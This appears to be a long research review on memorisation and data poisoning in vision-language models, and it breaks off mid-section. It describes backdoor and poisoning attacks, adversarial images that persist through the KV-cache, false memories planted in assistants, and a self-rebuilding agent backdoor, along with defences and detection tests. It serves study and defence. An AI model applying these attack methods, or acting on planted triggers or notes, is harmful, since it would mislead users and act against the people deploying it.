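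Both fine-tuning runs should train the same weights. Many VLM recipes train the connector along with a LoRA adapter, and a text-only model has no connector. The VLM therefore has extra room to store examples unless the researchers freeze the connector. The runs should also match in the number of examples, epochs and duplicates. A text version of the agency's dataset could replace each photograph with a written description and keep the caption as the answer.

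Answer length alone can create a gap in measured memorisation, because short answers are far easier to reproduce exactly than long ones. A VLM trained on short captions could therefore look far more prone to memorisation than a language model trained on long replies.

The test prompt is the hardest part to match between the two kinds of model. Researchers usually test a language model with the exact beginning of a training text. A VLM given a new photograph has a harder task, but one given the training photograph may have an easier one, because the picture suggests much of the caption. Subtracting the score of a model that never trained on the example, as in counterfactual memorisation, would correct for what a model can infer from the picture.

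### Names learned from photographs and from descriptions

*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* meets most of these conditions for the claim about data. The researchers invented 100 people and generated 100 photographs and 100 written descriptions of each. They fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with LoRA to name a person from either the photographs or the descriptions, then tested each resulting model on a new photograph and a new description of each person. The starting model, the LoRA settings and the answers were the same in both cases.

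When each epoch used a new photograph or description, the model learned nearly all the names in the medium it trained on. Both results were so close to 100% that the experiment can't show which medium is easier to memorise.

A difference did appear when the model trained repeatedly on a single photograph or description of each person. With descriptions, accuracy kept improving up to 100 epochs, but with photographs it fell after 25. The researchers call this overfitting, which may fit Ho and colleagues' claim, since a model that learns the background of one photograph instead of the face has stored the example too narrowly. But the test used only new photographs, so it doesn't measure how well the model remembered the ones it trained on.

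Names learned in one medium carried over only partly to the other. The table shows two runs in which the model also learned each person's favourite number from the name alone. It recalled 99% of these numbers when given the name. When given a photograph or a description, it first had to identify the person.

| Names learned from | Name, given a description | Name, given a photograph | Number, given a description | Number, given a photograph |
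|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 36% | 11% | 5% |
| Photographs | 64% | 100% | 27% | 65% |

The model made wider use of names it had learned from photographs than of names it had learned from text. Larger Gemma 3 models (12 and 27 billion parameters) learned more names in both media, but the rate at which names carried over hardly changed. Adding captioned pictures of similar invented people to the training data raised that rate, but adding ordinary captioned pictures did not.

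These results suggest that the agency could miss its planted captions if it asked the model only written questions about the politician. Correcting the name with text alone might also not be enough. After the researchers retrained the photograph model to attach different names to the descriptions, it lost many of the old names when given descriptions but kept most of them when given photographs.

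### Membership inference with and without the picture

Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026), in *Lost in Modality*, used six membership inference methods on four VLMs from the DeepSeek-VL and InternVL families, whose developers had trained them on part of ScienceQA, a collection of science questions. They used each method to distinguish those training questions from ScienceQA's test questions, once showing the model only the text and once showing it the picture as well.

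On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, all 48 results lay between 0.473 and 0.530, and adding the picture never changed a score by more than 0.03. This is weak evidence against a difference in memorisation, because methods that can't detect the training data can't show whether one model memorised more of it than another. Tong and colleagues point out that the test questions may also have leaked into the models' earlier training. The models had trained with the pictures in both conditions and differed only in whether they saw one at test time, so the comparison can't show whether training with pictures increases memorisation.

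In a second comparison, the outside questions came from AI2D, a collection of science diagrams. The picture often pushed scores well below 0.5. For one method on DeepSeek-VL, the score dropped from 0.540 to 0.330. A score of 0.330 means that the method usually ranks the two kinds of question the wrong way round, and reversing its ranking would give a score of 0.670. Tong and colleagues conclude that pictures mask the signs of membership, but in this case the picture reversed the signal and made it stronger. The signal may have little to do with memorisation, since a method could score well by telling AI2D from ScienceQA.

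### Right answers from the wrong pictures

The clearest support for Ho and colleagues comes from a question-answering test. In *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025) used WebQA, a benchmark in which a system first looks up sources and then answers from them. They take a correct answer after finding the wrong sources as a sign that the system relied on knowledge stored in its weights. By their measures, the rate of such answers was 15% to 25% higher for image-based questions than for text-based ones.

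One of the paper's measures divides a model's accuracy with deliberately wrong sources by its accuracy with the right ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, applied it to image questions only. The ratio was 0.32 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning, 0.77 for a fine-tuned Qwen2 and 0.82 for a smaller specialised model trained for 80 epochs. Fine-tuning also raised Qwen2's accuracy when given the wrong pictures from 26% to 45%.

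A model can have a high ratio without much memorisation, though. The answers were yes or no, colours, shapes and numbers. Suppose a model gets 72% of yes-or-no questions right with the correct pictures and guesses at random with the wrong ones. Its ratio is 0.50/0.72, or 0.69, although it has memorised nothing. The researchers also measured the ratio on WebQA's validation questions, which are separate from the training questions, so the correct answers were not simply copies of training examples. The models may have learned which answers are common for each kind of question. If so, the gap between images and text could mean only that the answers to questions about images are easier to guess.

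### Private details that don't matter to the task

A photograph contains many details that its caption leaves out, so it could give a VLM more to memorise than a short text does. The experiment with irrelevant favourite numbers in photographs tested this. Membership inference on the numbers started near 0.5 and reached about 0.70 after 100 epochs. Attempts to make the model write the numbers out almost always failed.

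*Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) looked for the same effect in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. The researchers added random private content, such as user IDs, to pictures used for fine-tuning on unrelated visual questions. The models recalled none of the IDs when asked directly, but their internal activity still differed when a picture contained private content from the training data. The researchers attribute this difference to the small batch of examples used in each update. If the only picture in a batch with a particular ID is also the only one whose answer is "yes", that update links the ID to the answer, even though the two are unrelated across the whole dataset.

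In both experiments, the models stored information in a way that a user would never notice from their answers. Neither experiment included a text-only model trained on irrelevant details in its prompts, so they don't show that pictures make such storage more likely. In the LLaVA and Qwen experiments, changing an example's text affected the gradients more than changing its picture.

### VLMs that memorise too little

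VLMs sometimes fail to memorise facts that researchers deliberately train them on. Studies of unlearning, the removal of specific information from a trained model, often begin by fine-tuning a VLM on facts about invented people. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on two widely used datasets of this kind and found that it had barely learned the facts it was later supposed to forget.

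They attribute the failure to two features of the data. First, it contained too little repetition. When they trained models on a single invented person, exact recall rose as they increased the number of questions from 20 to 200, although predictions suddenly worsened at 180. Second, the questions didn't name the person, so the model had to recognise the face and recall the fact in one step. Recall was best when 70% of the training questions gave the name.

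Kwon and colleagues then built a richer dataset, with 100 photographs and 100 questions for each of 20 invented people. After five epochs, the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA gave the exact personal detail for 91.5% of the training questions, compared with 13.3% before fine-tuning. The figure was 81.3% for new questions and new kinds of photograph. The corresponding figures for the 13-billion-parameter version were 96.4% and 88.0%.

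These results are evidence against the idea that VLMs readily store whatever their fine-tuning data contain. They don't rule out over-memorisation in Ho and colleagues' sense, where a model repeats concepts where they don't belong. A model could fail to learn an invented person's address and still put a famous politician's name under too many portraits, because it had already learned that name before fine-tuning.

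Al Mamun and colleagues' decoy attack provides no evidence of a gap either. It worked slightly less often on their three VLMs than on their three Llama models, but the models and secrets differed too much for a direct comparison.

### From déjà vu in CLIP to audio and video

Research on memorisation across pictures and text began with CLIP, a model that consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and mismatched pictures and captions different ones. It doesn't generate text, so researchers can't test for memorisation by asking it to complete a caption.

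In 2024, Jayaraman and colleagues got around this with a test for déjà vu memorisation, which *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes. They used the model being tested to find the public pictures whose vectors were closest to that of a training caption, and counted how many objects from the original training picture appeared in them. They then repeated the search with a reference model that had not trained on that caption and picture. If the search with the tested model found more of the objects, that model had memorised something about the picture. They found that CLIP memorised objects that the captions didn't mention.

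Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, replaced the search with a direct calculation. For a given picture and caption, they compute

memorisation = A(f) − A(g)

where f is a model that trained on the pair and g one that did not. A is the similarity between the picture and its caption, minus the picture's average similarity to unrelated captions and the caption's average similarity to unrelated pictures. Subtracting g's score removes the part of the match that any good model would find.

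They tested this with 5,000 pairs, 500 of which had wrong captions. The wrongly captioned pairs scored 0.586 on average and the others 0.440, so the model relied more on memory for captions that didn't fit their pictures. The agency's false captions are a subtler mismatch because only the name is wrong. The text encoder contributed more to memorisation than the image encoder.

In *MultiMem*, the same group (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to audio and video. They trained several CLIP-like models, including one for audio, images and text and another that added video. Text contributed most to memorisation, followed by video, images and audio. In the audio, image and text model, for example, adding noise to the text vectors during training lowered the memorisation score from 0.332 to 0.294, compared with 0.312 for the image vectors and 0.320 for the audio vectors. The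 most memorised examples were those whose audio, images and text were barely related.

These experiments don't show whether adding a medium makes a model memorise more. The score adds up the similarities between every pair of media, so a model with more media can score higher even if it memorises each pair no better. The experiments also used models that match inputs to one another, not models that answer questions about a recording or a film.

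### What could cause a gap

Small fine-tuning sets could make VLMs appear to memorise more than text-only models even if images had no effect. If a developer has only a few thousand captioned photographs and trains on them several times, the model will memorise more of them than it would of a million texts seen once. Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of repetition within VLMs, but did not compare them with a text-only model trained on equally few examples.

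A frozen image encoder might also contribute. If the encoder gives two faces similar vectors, fine-tuning can't teach it to separate them, so the language model has to fit the right name to small remaining differences, such as a tie or a background. In *MultiMem*, a model with four media scored 0.571 when its image encoder stayed frozen, compared with 0.488 for the usual version. But the frozen version also used a different loss, which matched the other media only to the images and not to one another, so either change could explain the higher score. The result also may not hold for VLMs that write text.

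A third possibility is that many pictures share one caption pattern. If fifty captions put the same name next to a suit and a podium, the model can lower its loss by learning to write that name whenever it describes a man in a suit, without attending to his face. This would explain over-memorisation in Ho and colleagues' sense better than the other two possibilities. None of the experiments above tested it, but researchers could fine-tune one model on photographs whose captions all follow a single pattern, and another on the same photographs with varied captions.

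If the caption pattern is responsible, the problem lies mostly in the language model, as several results already suggest. When a trigger word and a visual trigger appeared together, the models in BackdoorVLM relied almost entirely on the word. The middle layers of LLaVA's language model also learned the ImgTrojan attack far better than the connector did. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and Dapogny, 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate the causes of hallucinations in VLMs, and finds that they come largely from relying too much on background knowledge and on text, especially the user's instructions.

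A text-only model trained on the same captions might also learn to write the name too often. This error would have fewer chances to appear, because the model can't take a portrait of someone else as input. Counting wrongly named portraits would therefore show a difference between the two models even if both had memorised the name equally well.

It is also unclear where a VLM stores such a memory. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) proposes steering a text-only model's internal activity away from memorised text. It leaves open whether the corresponding activity in a multimodal model is shared between text and images or occurs in separate parts, such as the image encoder or the connector. Names transfer poorly between photographs and descriptions, which suggests that at least some of this activity is not shared.

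## How does memorised poison differ from an attack on the input?

Suppose the picture agency's captioning tool misnames the politician in a newspaper's photograph. The model may have memorised the forty planted captions, or someone may have altered the photograph's pixels to mislead a sound model. The agency can fix the problem of an altered photograph by deleting that file, but memorised captions put every photograph of the politician at risk until the agency repairs the model.

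### Changing the input or changing the weights

An input-level attack takes the model's weights θ as fixed and searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this as an optimisation problem. For a picture x, it comes to

minimise L_attack(x̃, θ) over x̃, subject to ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

L_attack is low when the model does what the attacker wants, and the condition keeps the altered picture x̃ close to the original.

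In data poisoning, the attacker can leave the user's input x alone and choose a set of planted examples P instead:

minimise L_attack(x, θ*(P)) over P, where θ*(P) minimises L_train(θ; D ∪ P) over θ

D is the clean data, and θ*(P) stands for the weights that training produces. *Witches' Brew* (2020) calls this a bilevel problem, because the attacker's minimisation contains the developer's. To score a candidate P exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on it, so most attackers take shortcuts. Shadowcast only matches the image encoder's vectors, and writing forty false captions requires no calculation. The formula is also idealised, since real fine-tuning stops well before a minimum and its result can depend on the random seed, as in the SilentCall experiments.

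Once an attacker has poisoned the training data, the developer's own training completes the attack. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse on clean ones.

Shadowcast puts its poisoned photographs into a training set, while Visual Memory Injection, a recent input-level attack, puts its altered pictures into a conversation. The pictures can look the same in both kinds of attack. In these two, they stay within 8/255 of the original colour values and take 2,000 optimisation steps to make.

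### What the attacker needs and whom the attack affects

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, also separates attacks on training from attacks on a deployed model. Attacks on a deployed model include adversarial images, jailbreak prompts and indirect prompt injection. Attackers usually type jailbreak prompts themselves, whereas in indirect prompt injection they hide instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads for someone else. Indirect injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

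In their simplest forms, input-level attacks and memorised poison differ as follows.

| | Attack on the input | Memorised poison |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harmful content sits | prompt, picture or document | weights |
| When the attacker must act | while the model is in use | before training ends |
| Who is affected | anyone whose conversation includes that input | anyone whose input meets the attacker's condition |
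| How long it lasts | while the input stays in the conversation | until someone changes the weights |
| What removes it | deleting or cleaning the input | repairing or retraining the model |

An input-level attack can still reach many people. Jain and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one adversarial image jailbroke a large population of AI agents. The attacker can also test an altered image on a copy of the model and publish it only if it works. Someone who adds poisoned captions to a public dataset can rarely run such a test.

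Memorised poison is harder to remove than an attack on the input. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares it with attacks that store malicious code in a website's database. That code sits in a particular record, whereas poison in the weights is more spread out, and so harder to find and delete. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which backdoors survived safety training on clean data, but clean training removed most of the effect of ImgTrojan's strongest version.

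### Backdoors need something in the input too

A backdoor has features of both kinds of attack, because it needs poisoned weights and a trigger in the input. *Witches' Brew* places backdoors between poisoning and input-level attacks. The trigger helps the attacker, who can add it to any picture later instead of choosing the target picture before training.

Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That is true of triggers the attacker has to supply, like a sticker or a made-up phrase, but innocent users can set off other backdoors themselves. SilentCall's backdoor switched on when the system date reached a certain year, and Jain and colleagues describe another that activates whenever the model discusses a particular object.

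A better way to classify a backdoor is to test its trigger on a clean model. A made-up trigger phrase has no effect, because the harmful response is stored in the poisoned model's weights. A jailbreak prompt, however, can weaken even a clean model's refusals. ImgTrojan combines the two, using a harmless picture as a trigger to make the poisoned model recall a jailbreak prompt. Jain and colleagues list ImgTrojan under both jailbreaks and poisoning.

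An attack's name is not a reliable guide to whether it changes the model's weights or only its input. *Thought-Transfer* describes "test-time backdoors", which attackers plant in system prompts or in a prompt's worked examples. These leave the weights unchanged and work only if the attacker can interfere with the prompt while the model is in use.

### A picture that stays in the conversation

Visual Memory Injection resembles a backdoor but involves no training. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) imagine an attacker who posts an attractive picture online. A user downloads it, asks a VLM where it was taken and gets a normal answer. Many turns later, the user asks which shares to buy, and the model recommends the company the attacker chose.

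To make such a picture, they maximise

log P(y₁ | t₁, x̃) + log P(y* | c, t*, x̃)

again with no colour value more than 8/255 from the original. The first term rewards a normal answer y₁ to the opening question t₁. The second rewards the attacker's answer y* to the later question t*, after a conversation c. During optimisation, they keep changing the length of c so that the attack doesn't depend on when the question comes.

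They tested three VLMs with seven or eight billion parameters and counted an attack as successful only if the planted recommendation appeared at the right moment and not before. The attack worked on some pictures for every model and every topic. It also worked after 25 unrelated turns, with more than 10,000 tokens between the picture and the question, although they had optimised the pictures for conversations of at most eight turns.

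The attack lasts this long without changing the model's weights because a VLM normally keeps a picture in its context for the whole conversation and processes it again for every answer. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) confirmed this by blocking the model's attention to the picture when the later question came, which reduced the original attack's success rate to 0%.

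Dobre and colleagues then designed pictures that keep influencing the model after they are hidden. A model's attention layers compute keys and values for each token, and software usually caches these to avoid computing them again. The model therefore computed the cached values for the words of its early answers while the picture was still visible, and the researchers optimised the pictures to affect those values. With the picture hidden at the crucial moment, the attack succeeded in about 80% to 90% of conversations about shares or political parties, and in 40% to 60% of those about cars or phones.

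Some systems replace a long conversation with a summary but keep the summary's cached values. The attack succeeded in 89% of conversations when the picture stayed visible until the model had written the summary, and in 70% when the model could attend to the picture only during the first turn. Both figures use the best of three attempts per picture, since a patient attacker would try more than once.

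To locate the effect, the researchers also took conversations in which the attack had worked, kept the text the same and rebuilt the cache with the clean picture. The attack then never succeeded. So even this version of the attack leaves the weights unchanged, but to clean the input a developer has to discard both the picture and everything the model computed from it.

### False memories in an external store

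Many assistants save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to get the assistant to save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The attacker never directly edits the weights or the notes, and is absent when the false note takes effect.

The attack works only if the assistant saves the note, retrieves it later and acts on it. The researchers tested each stage on six models that were current in spring 2026. When models managed their own notes, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false notes about preferences and behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For notes meant to change how an agent uses its tools, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%.

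A separate memory manager retrieved the false note for 90% to 98% of later requests on a related topic, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated requests. Once the models had the note, they acted on it in 42% to 89% of cases. With all three stages combined, the attack changed conversations in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases and agents' actions in 3.0% to 66.0% when the request was related.

These results complicate a distinction in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). The paper separates malicious text in documents or emails, which becomes active only if the system happens to retrieve it, from text in an assistant's long-term memory, which is guaranteed to reactivate. That guarantee holds if the system puts every note into every prompt. If the system selects notes by topic, as in Pulipaka and colleagues' main tests, a false note can go unused for a long time.

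Like memorised poison, a false note survives from one session to the next. But it is a readable sentence in a database, and deleting it ends the attack. Replacing the model might not help, since the new one would read the same notes. Pulipaka and colleagues effectively tested this by giving all six models notes with the same aims, and every model acted on a substantial share of the relevant ones.

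### When cleaning the memory fails

Deleting bad notes stops working if the model itself keeps writing them. Zou, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLVATTACK*, planted a backdoor that needs both a visual trigger and a contaminated memory. They fine-tuned small VLMs that operate apps and websites from screenshots, adding a coloured patch to 15% of the training samples. The training covered four situations:

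| | Memory empty or clean | Memory contains the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | normal action | normal action |
| Patch | normal action, with rare exceptions | attacker's action |

The rare exceptions start the process. After deployment, the agent eventually takes the attacker's action once and records it. The next time it retrieves that record and sees the patch, it is more likely to repeat the action, which adds another record. The weights do not change during this process.

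Without the training examples that paired the patch with a clean memory, the model took the attacker's action 93% of the time when it saw the patch, even with an empty memory. The attack would then be an ordinary backdoor, which anyone could find by trying the patch.

For all four kinds of example, the attack's success rate rose from about 0.5% before the memory had built up to more than 95% within 100 interactions. In four complete agent systems, the first harmful action came between the 3rd and the 21st interaction. These tests replayed recorded screenshots, so they don't measure how often an agent would encounter the patch in real use.

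Zou and colleagues then tried to clean the memory of one of these agents. At the 13th interaction, they removed every record of the attacker's action. The agent wrote new ones when it saw later screenshots with the patch, and the attack's success rate eventually reached 100%. Adding a batch of clean records once had no lasting effect either, and the rate again reached 100%. Adding clean records continuously lowered the average success rate, but over some stretches of ten interactions the agent still took the attacker's action about half the time.

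For comparison, the attack succeeded only 10% of the time when malicious records were put into the memory of an agent whose model had no backdoor. Most of the effect therefore depended on the weights. The memory acted as a second trigger that the agent could restore by itself.

### When inputs become training data

An attack can also begin as an input and end up in the weights, because some developers train their models on users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who gets a model to sometimes state a falsehood and rates those answers highly. After training on a few hundred such interactions, mixed with ordinary ones, the model repeated the falsehood in quite different contexts.

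They also measured the effect of this kind of training by inserting the rated answers directly. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, a seven-billion-parameter model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Deleting the ratings stops the attack only if the developer has not yet trained on them. After training, the model can repeat the falsehood to users who had no contact with the attacker.

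### Three tests for telling the cases apart

An investigator can try the same input on a different model, try a cleaned input on the same model, or repeat the question in a fresh session. The table shows the expected result of each test.

| Attack | Same input, clean model | Same model, clean input | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image or jailbreak prompt | may still work | stops | stops unless someone submits it again |
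| Visual Memory Injection | may still work | stops, if the system also rebuilds the cache | stops |
| False note in an assistant's memory | works if the new model reads the note | stops once the note is gone | continues while the store is attached |
| The agency's planted captions | stops | continues | continues |
| Backdoor with an artificial trigger | stops | stops until the trigger returns | returns with the trigger |
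| EvolvAttack | mostly stops | stops, then builds up again | continues unless the memory is empty, then can build up again |

The swap needs a model that never trained on the suspect data but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the misbehaviour continues, the input probably caused it, unless both models were built from the same poisoned base model. If it stops, the cause is still unclear, because an altered picture might fail on the clean model only because the weights are different. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that ordinary adversarial images rarely transfer between fine-tuned versions of a VLM, but that images designed to transfer succeeded more than 86.5% of the time. Schlarmann and Hein's pictures also worked about as well on two fine-tuned versions of the model they had attacked.

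To rule out a tampered input, the agency could have its own photographer take a new picture of the politician. If the tool still gives him the wrong name, the fault must be in the model. That fault could still be an ordinary mistake, so the agency also needs a model trained without the planted captions for comparison.

If the misbehaviour disappears with a clean picture, the agency can't yet rule out a backdoor, since cleaning may have removed its trigger. Copying a suspicious mark onto other pictures can't confirm a backdoor either, since Jain and colleagues describe patches that attackers have optimised to work across many pictures on unpoisoned models. The surest check is to retrain without the suspect examples and submit the same marked picture again, although this is expensive and requires access to the training data.

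### Input filters and safety tests

A filter on users' inputs would not detect anything wrong in the agency's case, because the photograph is genuine and the question is ordinary. Purification failed on Shadowcast's training pictures. Applying it to a user's photograph would not help either, because that cannot change a link the model has already learned. A filter could block a backdoor's trigger, but only if the developer knows what to look for. If the trigger is an ordinary word or a common object, blocking it would also block many honest requests.

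Filters are better suited to attacks whose harmful content is in the input. For example, Pulipaka and colleagues' best document scanner located the planted text with a score above 0.96 out of 1. But the filter has to act before the system computes or saves anything from the input. Removing a picture later would not stop Dobre and colleagues' attack, and removing a document later would leave the false note saved from it in place.

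Souly and colleagues warn that typical safety evaluations can also miss a backdoor. A tester can look for weaknesses to adversarial images by running the attacker's own search, which needs only the finished model, but has no such starting point for finding a backdoor. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests. A test with 1,000 ordinary requests would have about a 1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require about 300,000 requests.

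Even a tester who knows EvolvAttack's trigger would see almost nothing wrong in a new agent. To expose the attack, they would have to run the agent through a long series of interactions that include the trigger and let it save its own records along the way. The agency's captioning tool is simpler to test because it keeps no memory between photographs, but a test on thousands of portraits would still miss the planted name unless one of them showed the politician.

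## Which defences act on memorised poison, and how well do they work?

The picture agency could keep the forty false captions out of its dataset, weaken what the model learns from them, repair the weights after training, or change the model's computation each time someone submits a photograph. Early defences can prevent the model from memorising the poison, while later ones often leave it memorised and are meant only to keep it out of the answer.

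### How much a filter has to catch

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 500 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of them. The poisoned share falls from 5% to about 0.5%, but 50 poisoned examples remain. For backdoors with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share, and 50 can be plenty. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results makes these predictions:

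| Poisoned examples caught | Poisoned examples left | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 86% |
| 90% | 50 | 86% |
| 95% | 25 | 70% |
| 98% | 10 | 11% |
| 99% | 5 | 1% |

The filter has almost no effect until it catches more than 90% of the poisoned examples, after which each further percentage point makes a large difference. The exact thresholds are unreliable, since a similar formula underestimated how many examples GPT-3.5-Turbo needed. The thresholds also depend on the behaviour being implanted. SilentCall's backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, so a filter that caught 90% would have defeated an attacker who planted 5,000, because only 500 would have remained.

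An attacker who expects the filter to catch 90% of the poisoned examples can compensate by planting ten times as many, but this raises the risk that a person notices them.

### Removing duplicates and low-quality examples

Deduplication deletes repeated examples before training. The evidence for it comes from experiments on memorisation, such as the one on Java code, where models completed repeated passages far more often than unique ones. It should work well against the decoys that made models memorise a stranger's social security number, because they repeat one sentence with different numbers.

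Deduplication would do little to protect the agency, because the forty planted pairs contain different photographs and differently worded captions. A looser filter could delete examples with similar meanings, but it could also delete thousands of legitimate captions of football matches, which resemble one another too.

Quality selection scores each example, often with a language model, and keeps the best. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested how well this removes poison from text. They mixed 100 openly harmful examples with 1,900 harmless instructions, removed the lowest-scoring part of the mixture and fine-tuned three models on the rest. Another model then rated the answers to 330 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 1.28 before any fine-tuning:

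| Share of the dataset removed | Harmful examples left | Harm score | Harm score with harmless data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 4.64 | 2.74 |
| 10% | 30 | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| 30% | 6 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.69 | 1.73 |

Removing 70 of the 100 harmful examples lowered the score only from 4.64 to 4.28, roughly in line with the arithmetic above. With six left, most of the remaining harm also appeared after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. But the filter missed the same six examples when it removed 50% and 70% of the dataset. It caught them only when it removed 90%, which also discarded most of the harmless instructions.

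Because this poison has no trigger, the harm depends on the amount of harmless data as well as the number of harmful examples. In a separate test with specially written poison, Li and colleagues found that adding harmless instructions markedly reduced the harm, although the benefit levelled off as they added more. This fits the earlier finding that clean data dilutes a general slant better than it dilutes a backdoor.

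An attacker who knows about quality selection can defeat it. When the researchers optimised harmful examples to score well, more than 90% passed the strictest filter, and the three models' harm scores afterwards were between 3.30 and 4.01. The agency's attacker would need little optimisation, since getting one name wrong doesn't make a caption less fluent.

### Filtering pictures by attention

Believe Your Eyes (BYE), the method introduced in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, uses a sign of poisoning that a quality score would miss. When a backdoored VLM begins its answer to a picture containing a visual trigger, its attention tends to collapse onto the trigger. BYE therefore fine-tunes a model on the suspect data first, and then measures how widely the model spreads its attention over each training picture:

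H = − Σₜ aₜ log aₜ

Here aₜ is the share of the first answer token's attention that goes to the t-th visual token. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so H is about 6.4 if the model attends to all of them equally. If 90% of the attention goes to a single token and the rest is spread evenly, H is about 1.

The method uses only layers in which the training examples split into clearly separate high-entropy and low-entropy groups. It averages each example's entropy, H, over those layers, discards the low-entropy group and fine-tunes a fresh model on the rest. The developer doesn't need clean examples or knowledge of the trigger, but has to fine-tune twice.

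The researchers tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. They poisoned 10% of each dataset, using a small black square as the trigger and a fixed phrase as the planted answer. The table shows the results for LLaVA, with the number of leftover examples calculated from the detection rates. Normal performance is measured by accuracy, except on Flickr30k, which uses a standard caption score.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples left | Attack success before | Attack success after | Normal performance before | Normal performance after |
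|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 33 of 622 | 97.3% | under 0.1% | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| IconQA | 136 of 1,000 | 87.9% | 0.0% | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Flickr30k | 197 of 1,000 | 82.8% | 1.4% | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| RSVQA | 6 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 72.0 | 72.8 |

The 197 poisoned captions that BYE left in Flickr30k were not enough to implant the backdoor, although results on text backdoors suggest they should have been. Backdoors triggered by small visual marks may need more examples than those triggered by words. In BackdoorVLM, about 200 examples with a patch were mostly too few. BYE may also miss the examples in which the trigger drew the least attention, and these could be the ones that contribute least to the backdoor. Discarding a random fifth of the training data, which would leave about 800 poisoned captions, lowered attack success only to 81.5%.

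InternVL retained more of the backdoor, with success rates of 6.9% to 12.4% after filtering. These rates did not correspond to the number of poisoned examples left either. The rate was 7.2% on RSVQA, where about two remained, and 6.9% on IconQA, where about 90 remained.

The researchers imitated an attacker who knows the defence by spreading several patches across each picture so that no single patch would attract all the attention. BYE still caught 88.6% of the poisoned examples and kept attack success at 1.2%, but about a fifth of the examples it discarded were now clean.

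An attack that uses no patch is harder to detect. When learning the false name, the agency's model would probably attend to the politician's face, as it would for a true caption. Shadowcast's pictures contain no visible mark either. Even if the false captions did disturb the model's attention, the low-entropy group might be too small for the method to separate when only 40 of 20,000 examples are poisoned, instead of one in ten.

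### Changing what the model learns from suspicious answers

*BYORn*, a method for VLMs presented at ICML 2026, keeps the picture in a suspect example and replaces the answer, rather than deleting the whole example. A planted answer is often implausible under the pretrained model, given the picture and the question, so BYORn detects such answers during fine-tuning and substitutes ones that the model generates itself. This breaks the link between the trigger and the planted answer. The mathematical justification is that training then reduces an estimated upper bound on the loss over clean data.

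*BYORn* reports a better trade-off between attack success and normal performance than earlier defences, and says its method withstands attacks designed to get around it. The method also suits the agency's problem unusually well, because if the pretrained model recognises the politician, it should find the false name implausible, and the replacement caption would probably name him correctly. The method might also work on Shadowcast. The altered photograph of Biden looks like Trump to the image encoder, so the pretrained model should find Biden's name implausible in the caption, although a human checker would not.

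This defence can fail because fine-tuning is often meant to teach a model things that the pretrained model rates as unlikely. If the agency fine-tunes the model to name local councillors, the pretrained model's predictions will be less accurate than the captions. A defence that relies too heavily on those predictions could then replace correct names with wrong ones.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, leave the answers alone and change how strongly the model learns from them. For each example in a batch, they compare the probability of the training answer y with that of a standard refusal y_r:

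r = log [P(y | x) / P(y_r | x)]

A model with good safety training is more likely to refuse a dangerous request than to answer it, so r is low for a harmful example. The method gives each example a weight proportional to e^r, and the weights in a batch add up to one. Suppose a batch has 15 harmless examples with r = 0 and one harmful example with r = −5. Ordinary training would give each a weight of 1/16, or 0.0625. This method gives the harmful example a weight of about 0.0004, which reduces its influence on the update by a factor of about 140.

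Down-weighting harmful examples works only while the model is still more likely to refuse than comply. If harmful examples gradually erode that tendency, the defence gives them more weight and becomes less effective. Nguyen and colleagues therefore train the model beforehand so that its loss on known harmful examples is nearly flat, which makes the gradients from such examples small, and so that it still refuses after a simulated harmful update.

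They tested the defence on text-only models. In the standard setting, the fine-tuning data contained 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The harm score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that an automatic moderator flagged.

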